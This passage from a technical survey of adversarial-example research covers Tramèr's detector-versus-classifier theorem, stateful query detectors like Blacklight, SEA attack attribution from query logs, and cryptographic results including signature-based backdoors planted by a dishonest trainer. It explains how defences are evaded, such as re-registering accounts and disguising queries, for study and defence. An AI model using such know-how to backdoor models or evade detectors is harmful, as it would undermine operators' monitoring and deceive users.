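- The detector accepts z. Since z is within ε of x, the label must be y.
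- The detector rejects z, and the search finds an accepted input w. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to w, or ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector accepts w, so its label must again be y.
- The detector rejects z, and the search finds nothing. This cannot happen, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.

The classifier therefore returns y for every z within ε/2 of x.

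Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean point of class A at 0 and a clean point of class B at 1. A detector accepts only points within 0.1 of either clean point and labels them with that point's class. An attacker who starts at 0 with a budget of 0.8 cannot reach 0.9, the nearest point the detector labels B. Likewise, an attacker who starts at 1 cannot reach 0.1. The detector is therefore robust at 0.8, and the constructed classifier should be robust at 0.4.

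The detector rejects 0.4, so the classifier searches from 0 to 0.8. The only accepted points in that range are those up to 0.1, so it outputs A. For 0.6, it searches from 0.2 to 1.0, finds accepted points only from 0.9 upwards, and outputs B. For 0.5, the search could find either 0.1 or 0.9, so it could output either class. The theorem doesn't cover this input because 0.5 is more than 0.4 from both clean points.

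If the detector accepted points within 0.3 of the clean ones, an attacker could move the input from 0 to 0.8 and get the answer B. The detector would then no longer be robust at distance 0.8. The classifier could also fail at distance 0.4, because its search might find 0.75, which the detector would also accept as B.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets a string that matches neither message and knows there was an error. If noise flips only one digit, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearer message, so 001 becomes 000. Clean images correspond to the valid messages and the perturbation to the noise.

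The theorem also implies that some limits on classifiers apply to detectors. If no classifier, however long it computes, can be robust on more than a share r of images at ε/2, then no detector can be robust on more than a share r at ε. Limits that hold only for efficient classifiers do not carry over, because the classifier constructed from the detector is inefficient.

### The converse and its cost

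Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 on some share of images can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε on at least that share. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches everything within ε/2 for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

Suppose the attacker moves x to a point z within ε of x, and the detector accepts z with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z, including the point halfway between x and z. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x.

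On the line, a classifier that labels points below 0.5 as A and all others as B is robust at distance 0.4. The resulting detector accepts points below 0.1 as A and points at or above 0.9 as B. It is nearly the same as the original detector, but also accepts points beyond the two clean ones.

The first construction preserves accuracy on unaltered images, but the converse does not. The new detector rejects any unaltered image that lies within ε/2 of a point with a different label, even if the classifier labels the image correctly. The best l-infinity classifier for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Applying the converse to this classifier would produce a detector for 16/255 that rejects at least 20% of unaltered images, or about 200,000 false alarms on the website with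 a million images.

A certified classifier makes the search unnecessary because, for some inputs, it can prove that its label is the same everywhere within a given distance. The detector can then reject every input for which the proof fails. This adds false alarms, because the proof sometimes fails even when the label is constant.

### What published detectors had implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), the share of attacks that the detector misses. For these, Tramèr calculated

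robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + error rate on ordinary images).

One detector for CIFAR-10, for example, had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of at most 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%. Subtracting these from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. Some images may count toward more than one of these rates, so the paper's results may imply a higher figure.

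The table compares some of these figures with the best robust classifiers Tramèr knew of, tested at half the detector's budget.

| Data and detector's budget | Detector, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
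| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The first row is a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. If its robust accuracy were 75% at an l-2 distance of 2.9, the theorem would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Either the researchers had made an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification, or stronger attacks would break the detector.

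Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the best known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better, which fits nine of the 12. The other three, including the one implied by the ImageNet detector in the last row, were ahead by less than ten percentage points.

One detector for handwritten digits was claimed to achieve at least 74% at an l-2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, and a detector that rejected the 7 would be rejecting an ordinary image.

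Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The check therefore shows that the reported detection rates were very unlikely to hold against every attack within the budget, though it doesn't show that they were wrong for the attacks tested.

The same check applies to the detectors from 2026. VoteAlign missed at most 0.52% of attacks at 3/255 and rejected 0.027% of ordinary photographs. If these rates held against worst-case attacks, they would imply a classifier that loses only about half a percentage point of accuracy to any attack within 1.5/255, which is hard to believe. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far missed about 57% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with about 5% false alarms. For these rates, the formula gives an accuracy under attack of at most 38% at 4/255, well below the 79% that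 classifiers reach there, so this claim is not suspicious.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because a proof guarantees their robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results are close to what the theorem suggests, but they cover only one classifier method and one detector method. Tramèr also warns that computation can clearly help with certification, since one could in principle check every point within the budget.

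### Robust classifiers since then

Robust classifiers have improved slowly since Tramèr's comparison. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best 2021 entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record of 73.71% with a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024.

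The gap has therefore narrowed a little, but three of the four l-infinity claims for CIFAR-10 in the table still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. If no classifier on the leaderboard exceeds 73.71% at 8/255, none can exceed it at 10/255 or 13/255. Yet the detector at 20/255 implies 81% at 10/255, and the detector at 26/255 implies 80% at 13/255. The detector at 4/255 implies 96% at 2/255, while the most accurate model on the leaderboard classifies only 95.23% of unaltered photographs correctly.

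It is less clear how far the gap has closed for Miller and colleagues' detector, because the leaderboard tests l-2 attacks only at a budget of 0.5. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) raised the record at about that budget by 4.44 percentage points, to 84.86%. An improvement of similar size at a budget of 1.45 would close only about a tenth of the 45-point gap.

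The measured robust accuracies are also probably too high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that nobody can search every perturbation within the budget, so a tester counts an image as robustly classified when a set of strong attacks fails. One model on RobustBench scored 75.28% against the standard attacks and 73.10% after testers adapted an attack to it.

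Salvatore and colleagues also offer a reason why robust classification is hard. Starting from random noise, they generated many images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class. They estimated that these images spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 20 or fewer for real photographs of a class. A region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than the photographs did.

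Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be impossible at a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would be about 90%. In the remaining 10% or so, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it suggests another way to check claims about detectors. A detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that outperforms people at 8/255.

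### Whether more computation would rescue detectors

The constructed classifier has to search the inputs within ε/2 of the one it received for one that the detector accepts. This search may be infeasible when the detector is a deep network. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of good detectors, because a good detector would imply only an inefficient robust classifier, and inefficient robust classifiers may be easy to build.

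Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to build such a classifier. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task, learning a more robust classifier requires more data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. The construction also uses its unlimited computation only when it labels an input, which is probably less useful than having unlimited computation during training.

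Later work makes the contrast between data and computation less sharp, because developers can use computation to make additional training data that improves robustness. Wang et al. improved robust accuracy at 8/255 by 4.58 percentage points by training on images from a generative model, with no external photographs. Bartoldson et al. trained their best model on 300 million such images.

However, the improvement requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited training data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. They conclude that progress will require better algorithms and architectures.

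These results concern computation during training. Evidence about computation when labelling an input is more relevant and mostly supports Tramèr. A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, reviews this evidence. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested defences that use extra computation on each input and found that none improved on ordinary robust classifiers under adaptive attack. Reasoning language models often become more robust when they compute for longer, but they perform a different task.

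There are also artificial tasks for which robust classifiers exist but no efficient method can learn one. Tramèr doubts that image recognition is one of them, because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, which means some efficient process must exist. But this doesn't show that researchers will find an efficient robust classifier before they find a good detector. The argument that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, even when efficiency matters, is therefore a reasonable judgment about current methods, but a detector that survives years of attacks could still overturn it.

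### Attacks and detectors outside the theorem

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which does not hold for the usual measure of adversarial patches, small areas that an attacker can change completely. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. In a row of 100 pixels, changing only the first or only the last pixel takes a patch of size 1, but a single patch that changes both has to cover all 100. The search from a patched image could therefore find an accepted image with two separate patches, and a detector that is robust to single patches may label that image wrongly.

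Counting changed pixels anywhere in the image would give a true distance, but the theorem would then apply only to detectors that also withstand scattered changes, which patch detectors aren't designed to do.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes another case, from work by Balcan and colleagues, in which the attacker moves an image's internal features along randomly chosen directions. Any classifier that must always answer is provably vulnerable to this attack, while one that can abstain can withstand it. This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, which covers attacks limited by distance.

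Tramèr's definition also makes detection look easier than it is in some applications, because it lets a detector reject even the tiniest change without penalty. Chen and colleagues examined a detector for handwritten digits that was robust on 75.5% of images at an l-infinity distance of 0.4. For 99.3% of test images, it rejected at least one change of 0.02 or less. A self-driving car that rejected every slightly altered speed-limit sign would repeatedly need human help.

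They therefore study detectors that must label small changes correctly, up to a fraction α of the budget, and may reject only larger ones. For two classes, they show how to build such a detector from a classifier that is robust at a distance of

max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε),

where δε is how close to the classifier's boundary an input must be for the detector to reject it. The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which makes the required distance (1 + α)ε/2. If α is 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. If the detector must correctly label changes up to half the budget, it needs a classifier that is robust at three quarters of the budget. If α is 1, the option to reject gives no advantage. Chen and colleagues also prove that their bound cannot be improved for all data.

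The theorem is about worst-case attacks, so a detector fails on x if any input within the budget fools it, even if no attacker could find that input. Cryptography can make such inputs infeasible to find. In 2020, Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to build classifiers that withstand every efficient attacker, for artificial data on which no classifier withstands an attacker with unlimited computation.

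Detectors that rely on a secret raise the same issue. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection rates of 84% to 90% against attackers who know the detector's design but not a secret string of bits. The theorem would apply to this result only if the detector also withstood attackers who knew the string.

Query-free attackers are even further from the worst case, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches most of their attacks. The limited-knowledge tests in the previous section are more direct evidence that detection is hard, because attacks on a copy of the detector usually transferred to the original.

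### Detection and mitigation in cryptographic terms

Gluch and Goldwasser study attackers who have limited computing power but can submit any input, however different from the training data. In their set-up, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and submits an input, and a defender responds. In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the input. It must flag very few ordinary inputs but almost all inputs that an efficient attacker uses to make the model answer wrongly. In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace the model's answer with its own, so an attack succeeds only if the final answer is wrong and the defender does not flag the input.

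They prove that for classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator by outputting the model's answer along with its flag. Conversely, a detector can run a mitigator and raise a flag if the mitigator raises one or gives a different answer from the model. Each input has only one correct label, so if the model is wrong and the mitigator is right, their answers must differ.

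This needs no search and no distance, so it avoids two limits of Tramèr's theorem. But mitigation here is easier than robust classification because the defender may still flag inputs, so the result doesn't turn a detector into a classifier that always answers.

Comparing two models' answers doesn't work for generative models, because a prompt can have many valid answers. Two good models asked for a poem will almost never write the same one, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag nearly every input.

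Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs only up to a level roughly proportional to K. The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers until the model fails, which takes a number of rounds proportional to √K.

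Encryption hides the level of some inputs from the defender, so the input that made the model fail looks like any other. The attacker chose the encryption key and can check each answer. The defender cannot detect the attack even with far more examples than the trainer had, but a mitigator can produce a valid answer with about √K additional examples, where K is the number the trainer used. If the trainer used a million examples, the mitigator can do this with on the order of a thousand more.

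The proof shows that a system can sometimes handle bad inputs correctly even when it fails to detect them. However, the proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, and the task is artificial.

Another cryptographic construction comes closer to a query-free attack. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) defines a transferable attack as an efficient way to generate inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every efficient defender. It proves that every learning task has a transferable attack, a defence or a watermark. A watermark here is a hidden weakness that the model's owner can use to identify the model.

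In the later version of their paper, Gluch and Goldwasser build a transferable attack from ordinary public-key encryption. Each normal input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a model can get by reading the visible one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another, chosen independently, in the visible position. Without the private key, no efficient defender can tell whether the bits match, or guess the label correctly much more than half the time. The attacker never needs to see or query the defender's model.

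The same paper shows how to add such a weakness to any learning task by attaching an encrypted bit that can flip the label, so no method can detect query-free attacks on every task. We can conclude little from this about image filters, because the label of a real photograph doesn't depend on an encrypted bit.

A dishonest trainer can also hide a backdoor in the model itself by adding a check for a digital signature. Anyone with the signing key can then make almost any input adversarial by changing it slightly. Someone who can only query the model cannot detect the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) study how to remove the effect of such backdoors without finding them. Their method works for linear functions and low-degree polynomials, where the correct answer for one input can be computed from the answers for others.

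### Abstaining when unlabelled test data are available

Tramèr's theorem assumes a detector that is fixed before the test inputs arrive. A system that collects a batch of inputs before labelling any of them can sometimes do better. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, then decides which inputs to label and which to reject. It guarantees few wrong labels in the batch and few rejections of ordinary inputs, even if an attacker with unlimited computation chose the test inputs freely.

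According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), this kind of guarantee requires both being able to reject inputs and seeing the test inputs in advance. For instance, if all the training examples lie between 0 and 1 on a line, they may not determine the label of a test input at 5, and a system that must answer has to guess. The guarantee on rejections covers only ordinary inputs. The algorithm may abstain on some or even all of the test inputs, as *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) points out.

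*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to small perturbations. It used Tramèr's second construction to reject inputs close to the classifier's boundary, and chose the classifier after seeing the test batch. In theory, this tolerates perturbations three times as large as those tolerated by a system that sees the batch but cannot reject inputs. The number of training examples it needs also grows much more slowly with the classifier's complexity than in the known guarantees for rejection alone. However, the construction is inefficient and may fail to find a suitable classifier.

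Their practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. But ordinary classifiers had already reached 79% at half that perturbation size, so the result is no better than Tramèr's factor of two would suggest. Palumbo and colleagues also report that the 2020 algorithm performed poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

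A guarantee about the error rate in a batch offers little protection against a single attack. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives the 2020 algorithm's error rate as roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the possible classifiers are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1% when d = 100 and n = 1,000,000. On the website with a million images, the algorithm could make 10,000 mistakes and still meet the guarantee, and all 100 adversarial images could be among them.

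## What a record of queries reveals about an attack

An attacker who builds an adversarial example by querying the target leaves a record of queries, often thousands of images long. HopSkipJump, for example, needs only the target's labels. It starts from an image that the target already mislabels and moves it towards the original photograph in steps. At each step, it sends many copies of the current image, each with different random noise, and uses the labels to estimate the gradient. It then searches along a line for the boundary where the label changes. According to *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025), about 96% of HopSkipJump's queries go into estimating gradients and most of the rest into line searches.

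An operator who keeps these queries can try to stop the attack while it is under way, or work out afterwards which attack it was.

### Stateful detection

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed comparing each input with the same user's earlier ones. The operator keeps a record of each user's recent images. When a new image arrives, the detector measures its average distance from the k most similar images in that record and raises an alarm if the distance is too small.

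Comparing raw pixels would be easy to evade, because shifting or rotating an image slightly changes most of its pixel values. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a network, called a similarity encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers. During training, the encoder sees one pair of similar images, with encodings e₁ and e₂, and one pair of different images, with encodings e₃ and e₄. It learns to minimise

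‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

The first term pulls the similar pair together, and the second pushes the different pair apart until the distance between them reaches m. The operator can store the encodings instead of the images, which saves space and reduces the privacy risk.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if users sent them in random order. The operator closes any account that raises an alarm, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. They measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need, and suggested combining it with adversarial training to cover attacks that send no queries.

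However, new accounts are often easy to get. Li, Shan and colleagues, in *Blacklight*, describe an attacker who opened a new account after every ban. The 2019 defence caught 6 of the attacker's 328 queries, and the other 322 were enough for the attack to succeed. Pooling all users' queries would solve this, but the 2019 method took 12 seconds to compare one new image with a million stored ones.

Blacklight, published in 2022, pools the queries and compares short fingerprints instead:

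1. It adds a secret random offset to each pixel value and rounds the result down to a coarse step, by default 50 on the 255-step scale.
2. It writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window along it. With a window of 20 values, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It applies a one-way hash to each window. This is a function that returns a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input.
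4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. It flags the image if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any one earlier image.

Suppose six neighbouring pixels have the values 40, 47, 112, 118, 203 and 198. If we ignore the secret offset, these round down to steps 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 3. If the next query changes the values to 42, 45, 113, 116, 201 and 199, the steps stay the same, so all the hashes match. If the last pixel instead rises to 202, its step becomes 4, but only the windows that contain it get a new hash. With windows of three values, three of the four hashes would still match. The attacker can't predict which windows will supply the 50 hashes used for comparison.

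Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four sets of images. The table shows five of the attacks on ImageNet. The first column of figures gives the average number of queries an attack needed without a defence.

| Attack | Queries needed | Queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| SurFree | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
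| ECO | 11,304 | 2 | 99.6% |
| NES, labels only | 63,492 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Boundary Attack | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

Blacklight detected every attack in these tests. When it also refused to answer flagged queries, none succeeded within 100,000 queries.

It wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of frames from online videos. On the website with a million images, the first rate would mean about 3,700 false alarms, but here the operator can tell many of them from real ones. If the operator only recorded alarms and let queries through, a single HopSkipJump attack would raise about 12,200 alarms, nearly all for versions of the same picture. The rarity of attacks is therefore much less of a problem for a stateful detector than for one that judges single inputs.

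Honest users who send near-duplicates, such as frames from a security camera, are hard to tell apart from attackers. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more of these users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates that a general class of stateful defences can achieve.

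### Changes between queries and the model's answers

More recent detectors look for signs of an attack that a series of similar photographs is less likely to show. Park and colleagues compare the changes from one query to the next. Suppose an attacker sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where x is the current image and each u is random noise of length r. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so multiplying the changes together leaves only −u₂ · u₂, or −r². Each change has length √2 r, which gives

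cosine between the changes ≈ −r² / (√2 r × √2 r) = −0.5.

HopSkipJump does produce a sharp peak at −0.5. NES, another attack that estimates gradients from random noise, peaks at −0.71 because it sends each noise pattern and then its opposite. The values for ordinary photographs are much more spread out.

The GWAD detector makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and gives it to a small neural network, which decides whether an attack is under way and which of six it is. It detected each attack at least 99.4% of the time on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but was less reliable at naming the attack. On CIFAR-10, it always detected the SimBA attack but named it correctly only 5.6% of the time, and on ImageNet it named Sign-OPT correctly 62.5% of the time. It also raised false alarms on 18% of near-identical film frames, compared with 25% for Blacklight.

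Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) also examine the model's answers in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift during an attack. Their detector groups similar queries and, once a group has 15 members, applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series are correlated with earlier ones.

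In one experiment, Lee and colleagues hid 50 attack queries among 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 camera stills. Averaged over five attacks on ImageNet, their method caught almost all the attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were benign. Blacklight with its default settings caught 91%, and 42% of the queries it flagged were benign. In a test on 100 series of successive camera stills with the ImageNet settings, Blacklight flagged 96 series and the new method flagged none. The answers for benign images can also drift, such as in footage of a sunset, so other footage might cause more false alarms.

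Attackers have weakened some stateful defences by adapting their queries to them. But if the operator keeps a log, an attack's queries remain in it even when the attack gets past a detector.

### How SEA identifies an attack from its queries

Gao and colleagues designed SEA for use after an attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed it. The investigator has the adversarial image and the stored queries, but does not need to know which accounts sent the queries.

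To extract an attack's queries from the record, SEA starts with the adversarial image and adds every stored query whose pixels have a correlation of at least 0.5 with it. It then adds every query that correlates this strongly with any of those, and continues until it finds no more. When Gao and colleagues mixed query traces with 1,000 unrelated photographs, SEA recovered 96% of the attack queries on average and almost never included an unrelated photograph. It can't recover queries that look nothing like the final image, such as the pure noise that some attacks begin with.

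Queries from two attacks on the same photograph look similar because each is mostly the photograph itself. SEA subtracts each query from the next, which largely removes the photograph and leaves what the attack changed between queries. Even a person can see in these differences where HopSkipJump stops estimating a gradient and starts a line search.

To find the procedures an attack uses, SEA treats the attack as a hidden Markov model. This kind of model describes a process that moves between hidden states, each of which tends to produce certain observable results. Here, the hidden states are the attack's procedures, and the observable results are the differences between queries. Gao and colleagues' library contains 12 procedures: repeating the previous query, four kinds of random noise, five kinds of patterned change, a line search, and blending the original image with an altered one. For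 each procedure, the library specifies how likely each difference is.

**Making a fingerprint.** SEA then estimates how often each procedure leads to each of the others. Suppose an attack uses only noise (N) and line searches (L), in the order N N N L N N N L. Noise leads to more noise four times out of six and to a line search twice, while a line search always leads back to noise:

| From | To N | To L |
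|---|---|---|
| N | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| L | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An attack that alternates between the two, N L N L N L N L, has 0 and 1 in the first row of its table and 1 and 0 in the second. The two attacks use the same procedures but have different tables, which are called transition matrices. SEA can't observe the procedures directly, so it searches for the 12 by 12 matrix that makes the observed differences most likely and uses that matrix as the attack's fingerprint.

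**Matching it.** If X is the extracted series of queries, SEA chooses

the known attack A with the highest Pr(X | A),

which is the probability that attack A would produce X. Once it has several fingerprints of each attack, it can instead compare the new matrix with each attack's average, using the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 for identical matrices and about 0.76 for the two in the example. The probability rule treats all attacks as equally common beforehand, so an investigator who knows that one is much more popular should take that into account separately.

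A company can send a fingerprint to other companies without sharing any users' images. SEA can also list the most likely procedure behind each query, so an investigator can check how SEA reached its answer.

### How accurate SEA is

Gao and colleagues tested SEA on 11 variants of eight attacks, with at most 1,000 queries per attack. They gave it one trace of each variant and used it to identify the variant behind each remaining trace, so every test was like a second incident. They report that SEA's first choice was right in over 90% of tests (top-1 accuracy) and that the right answer was among its first three choices in over 95% (top-3 accuracy).

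Those figures fit ImageNet best, where the accuracies were 91% to 93% and about 97%. On the small images of CIFAR-10, top-1 accuracy was 80% to 83%, and it rose above 90% when SEA had more traces of each attack. Random guessing among 11 variants would be right 9% of the time. Top-1 accuracy was still 84% to 91% when the known trace and the new one came from attacks on different ImageNet models.

SEA also exposed errors in the software that attackers use. Gao and colleagues ran the same attacks with the same settings in two public libraries, ART and BlackboxBench. For Sign-OPT and Square, the procedures SEA listed for ART included many repeated queries that were missing from BlackboxBench's traces. The researchers read ART's code and found three bugs that made it send the same image again when it could have reused the previous answer. More than half of the queries from these two attacks in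 ART version 1.14 were duplicates. After the researchers fixed the bugs, the traces from the two libraries looked alike.

An investigator who finds the same duplicate queries in a real trace has evidence that the attacker used an unpatched copy of ART. The final image would not contain this evidence, because repeating a query doesn't change the pixels. A defender who has only the final image lacks both the order of the attack's steps and such clues about the attacker's tools.

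### Why a fixed trace favours the investigator

An attacker can adapt to a detector that is already in place, but an investigator works after the attack and can adapt to it. The attacker can't change stored queries without breaking into the operator's logs, and the investigator can keep trying new methods of analysis on them.

Gao and colleagues tested this by disguising HopSkipJump with dummy queries. The attacker mixed each batch of real queries with noisy copies and ignored the answers to the copies. This was a hard test because HopSkipJump uses similar noise. SEA's top-1 accuracy fell from 93% to about 58% on the first disguised attack, although the correct answer was still in its top three about 95% of the time. After they added one disguised trace to the database, SEA identified the attack every time on the second incident.

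When the attacker disguised HopSkipJump by interleaving it with a different attack on the same image, SEA recognised the second incident between 71% and 92% of the time, depending on the other attack. When the attacker instead rotated each query by a random angle of up to 10 degrees, SEA extracted fewer of the queries. Its accuracy was then 55% to 83% with one known trace of each attack, and above 90% with five.

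Recognising a disguise when it appears again links the two incidents, but it reveals the underlying attack only if an investigator has already identified it. Someone who keeps revising the analysis until it matches the trace to an attack may get that match by chance, so they should also test each revision on traces whose source they know.

The operator must also have kept the queries as images, because SEA needs pixels to compute differences and cannot use the hashes that Blacklight stores. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes uncompressed, but one shrunk to 32 by 32 takes only 3. Gao and colleagues found that SEA could still reach 90% accuracy on pictures of that size once it had enough fingerprints. Some operators cannot store even these small pictures for privacy reasons.

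### What SEA cannot tell an investigator

Gao and colleagues define an attack's identity by its behaviour, so two programs that behave alike count as the same attack. They do this because infinitely many programs could have produced a given series of queries, so SEA doesn't establish the exact algorithm. SEA also doesn't identify the person behind an attack, and one person can leave very different traces by switching attacks.

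SEA normally has to return the closest match among the behaviours in its database, even if none is right. Gao and colleagues also tried letting it return "unknown" when no fingerprint was similar enough. When they removed each attack from the database in turn, SEA's first result was "unknown" 46% of the time. Most of the confusion was between closely related attacks, such as the l-2 and l-infinity versions of HopSkipJump. Such a mistake could still point an investigator towards the right family of attacks.

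SEA also has a rule for deciding whether an attack occurred. If SEA or Blacklight can't find many similar earlier queries, Gao and colleagues regard a misclassified image as an honest error, because an honest user has usually not sent hundreds of versions of the image beforehand.

This rule is sensible for query-based attacks, but it would give the wrong answer for every successful query-free attack. The extraction step would find only the adversarial image, and without a second query, SEA could not compute a difference, infer a procedure or compare transition matrices. Gao and colleagues exclude transfer attacks from SEA's scope because they consider detecting them an unsolved problem.

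Suppose the website's classifier mislabels 5% of its million images and all 100 adversarial images fool it. If the attackers sent no earlier queries, the rule would group the 100 attacks with about 50,000 ordinary errors, and the attacks would make up 0.2% of the total. An attacker who tries five finished versions would leave four differences, which is very little data for estimating a matrix with 144 entries.

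The rule can also fail when the attacker did query the target. Li and colleagues expect operators of stateful detectors to clear their stored queries every day or two to save space. If somebody notices the misclassified image a month later and no other log exists, the operator can't tell a 12,000-query attack from one that sent a single image.

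## What a single adversarial input reveals about how it was made

An investigator with one adversarial image and no query trace can look for clues only in the image. The attacker computed the perturbation δ from the original photograph, an attack method with its settings, and a surrogate. Several groups have trained neural networks to infer the method, and in some cases properties of the surrogate, from the altered image.

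Much of this research began with Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced around 2020. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) quotes DARPA as wanting "techniques that automatically reverse engineer the tool-chains behind attacks". A tool-chain here means the software, models and settings that produced the input.

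### Traces of the method and the surrogate

The size and position of the changes depend on the attack method. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, except where that would take the pixel past pure black or white. Three PGD steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by 0.03 or by only 0.01, because one step may reverse another. A mid-grey pixel that has changed by 0.01 is therefore evidence against FGSM with a budget of 0.03. An adversarial patch changes only one area. A universal attack adds the same perturbation to many photographs, so two altered images may share it.

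The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient by working backwards through every layer, so the design of those layers leaves traces in the perturbation.

Each filter in a convolutional layer has a kernel, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. With a 3 by 3 kernel, each output depends on 9 neighbouring positions, and with a 7 by 7 kernel it depends on 49. This probably affects how similar the gradients of neighbouring pixels are. The layer then passes its outputs through an activation function. ReLU, the most common one, turns negative values into zero and blocks the gradient there, whereas tanh squeezes values into the range −1 to 1. People can't see the resulting differences in a photograph, but a network may learn them from enough examples.

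### Identifying the attack method

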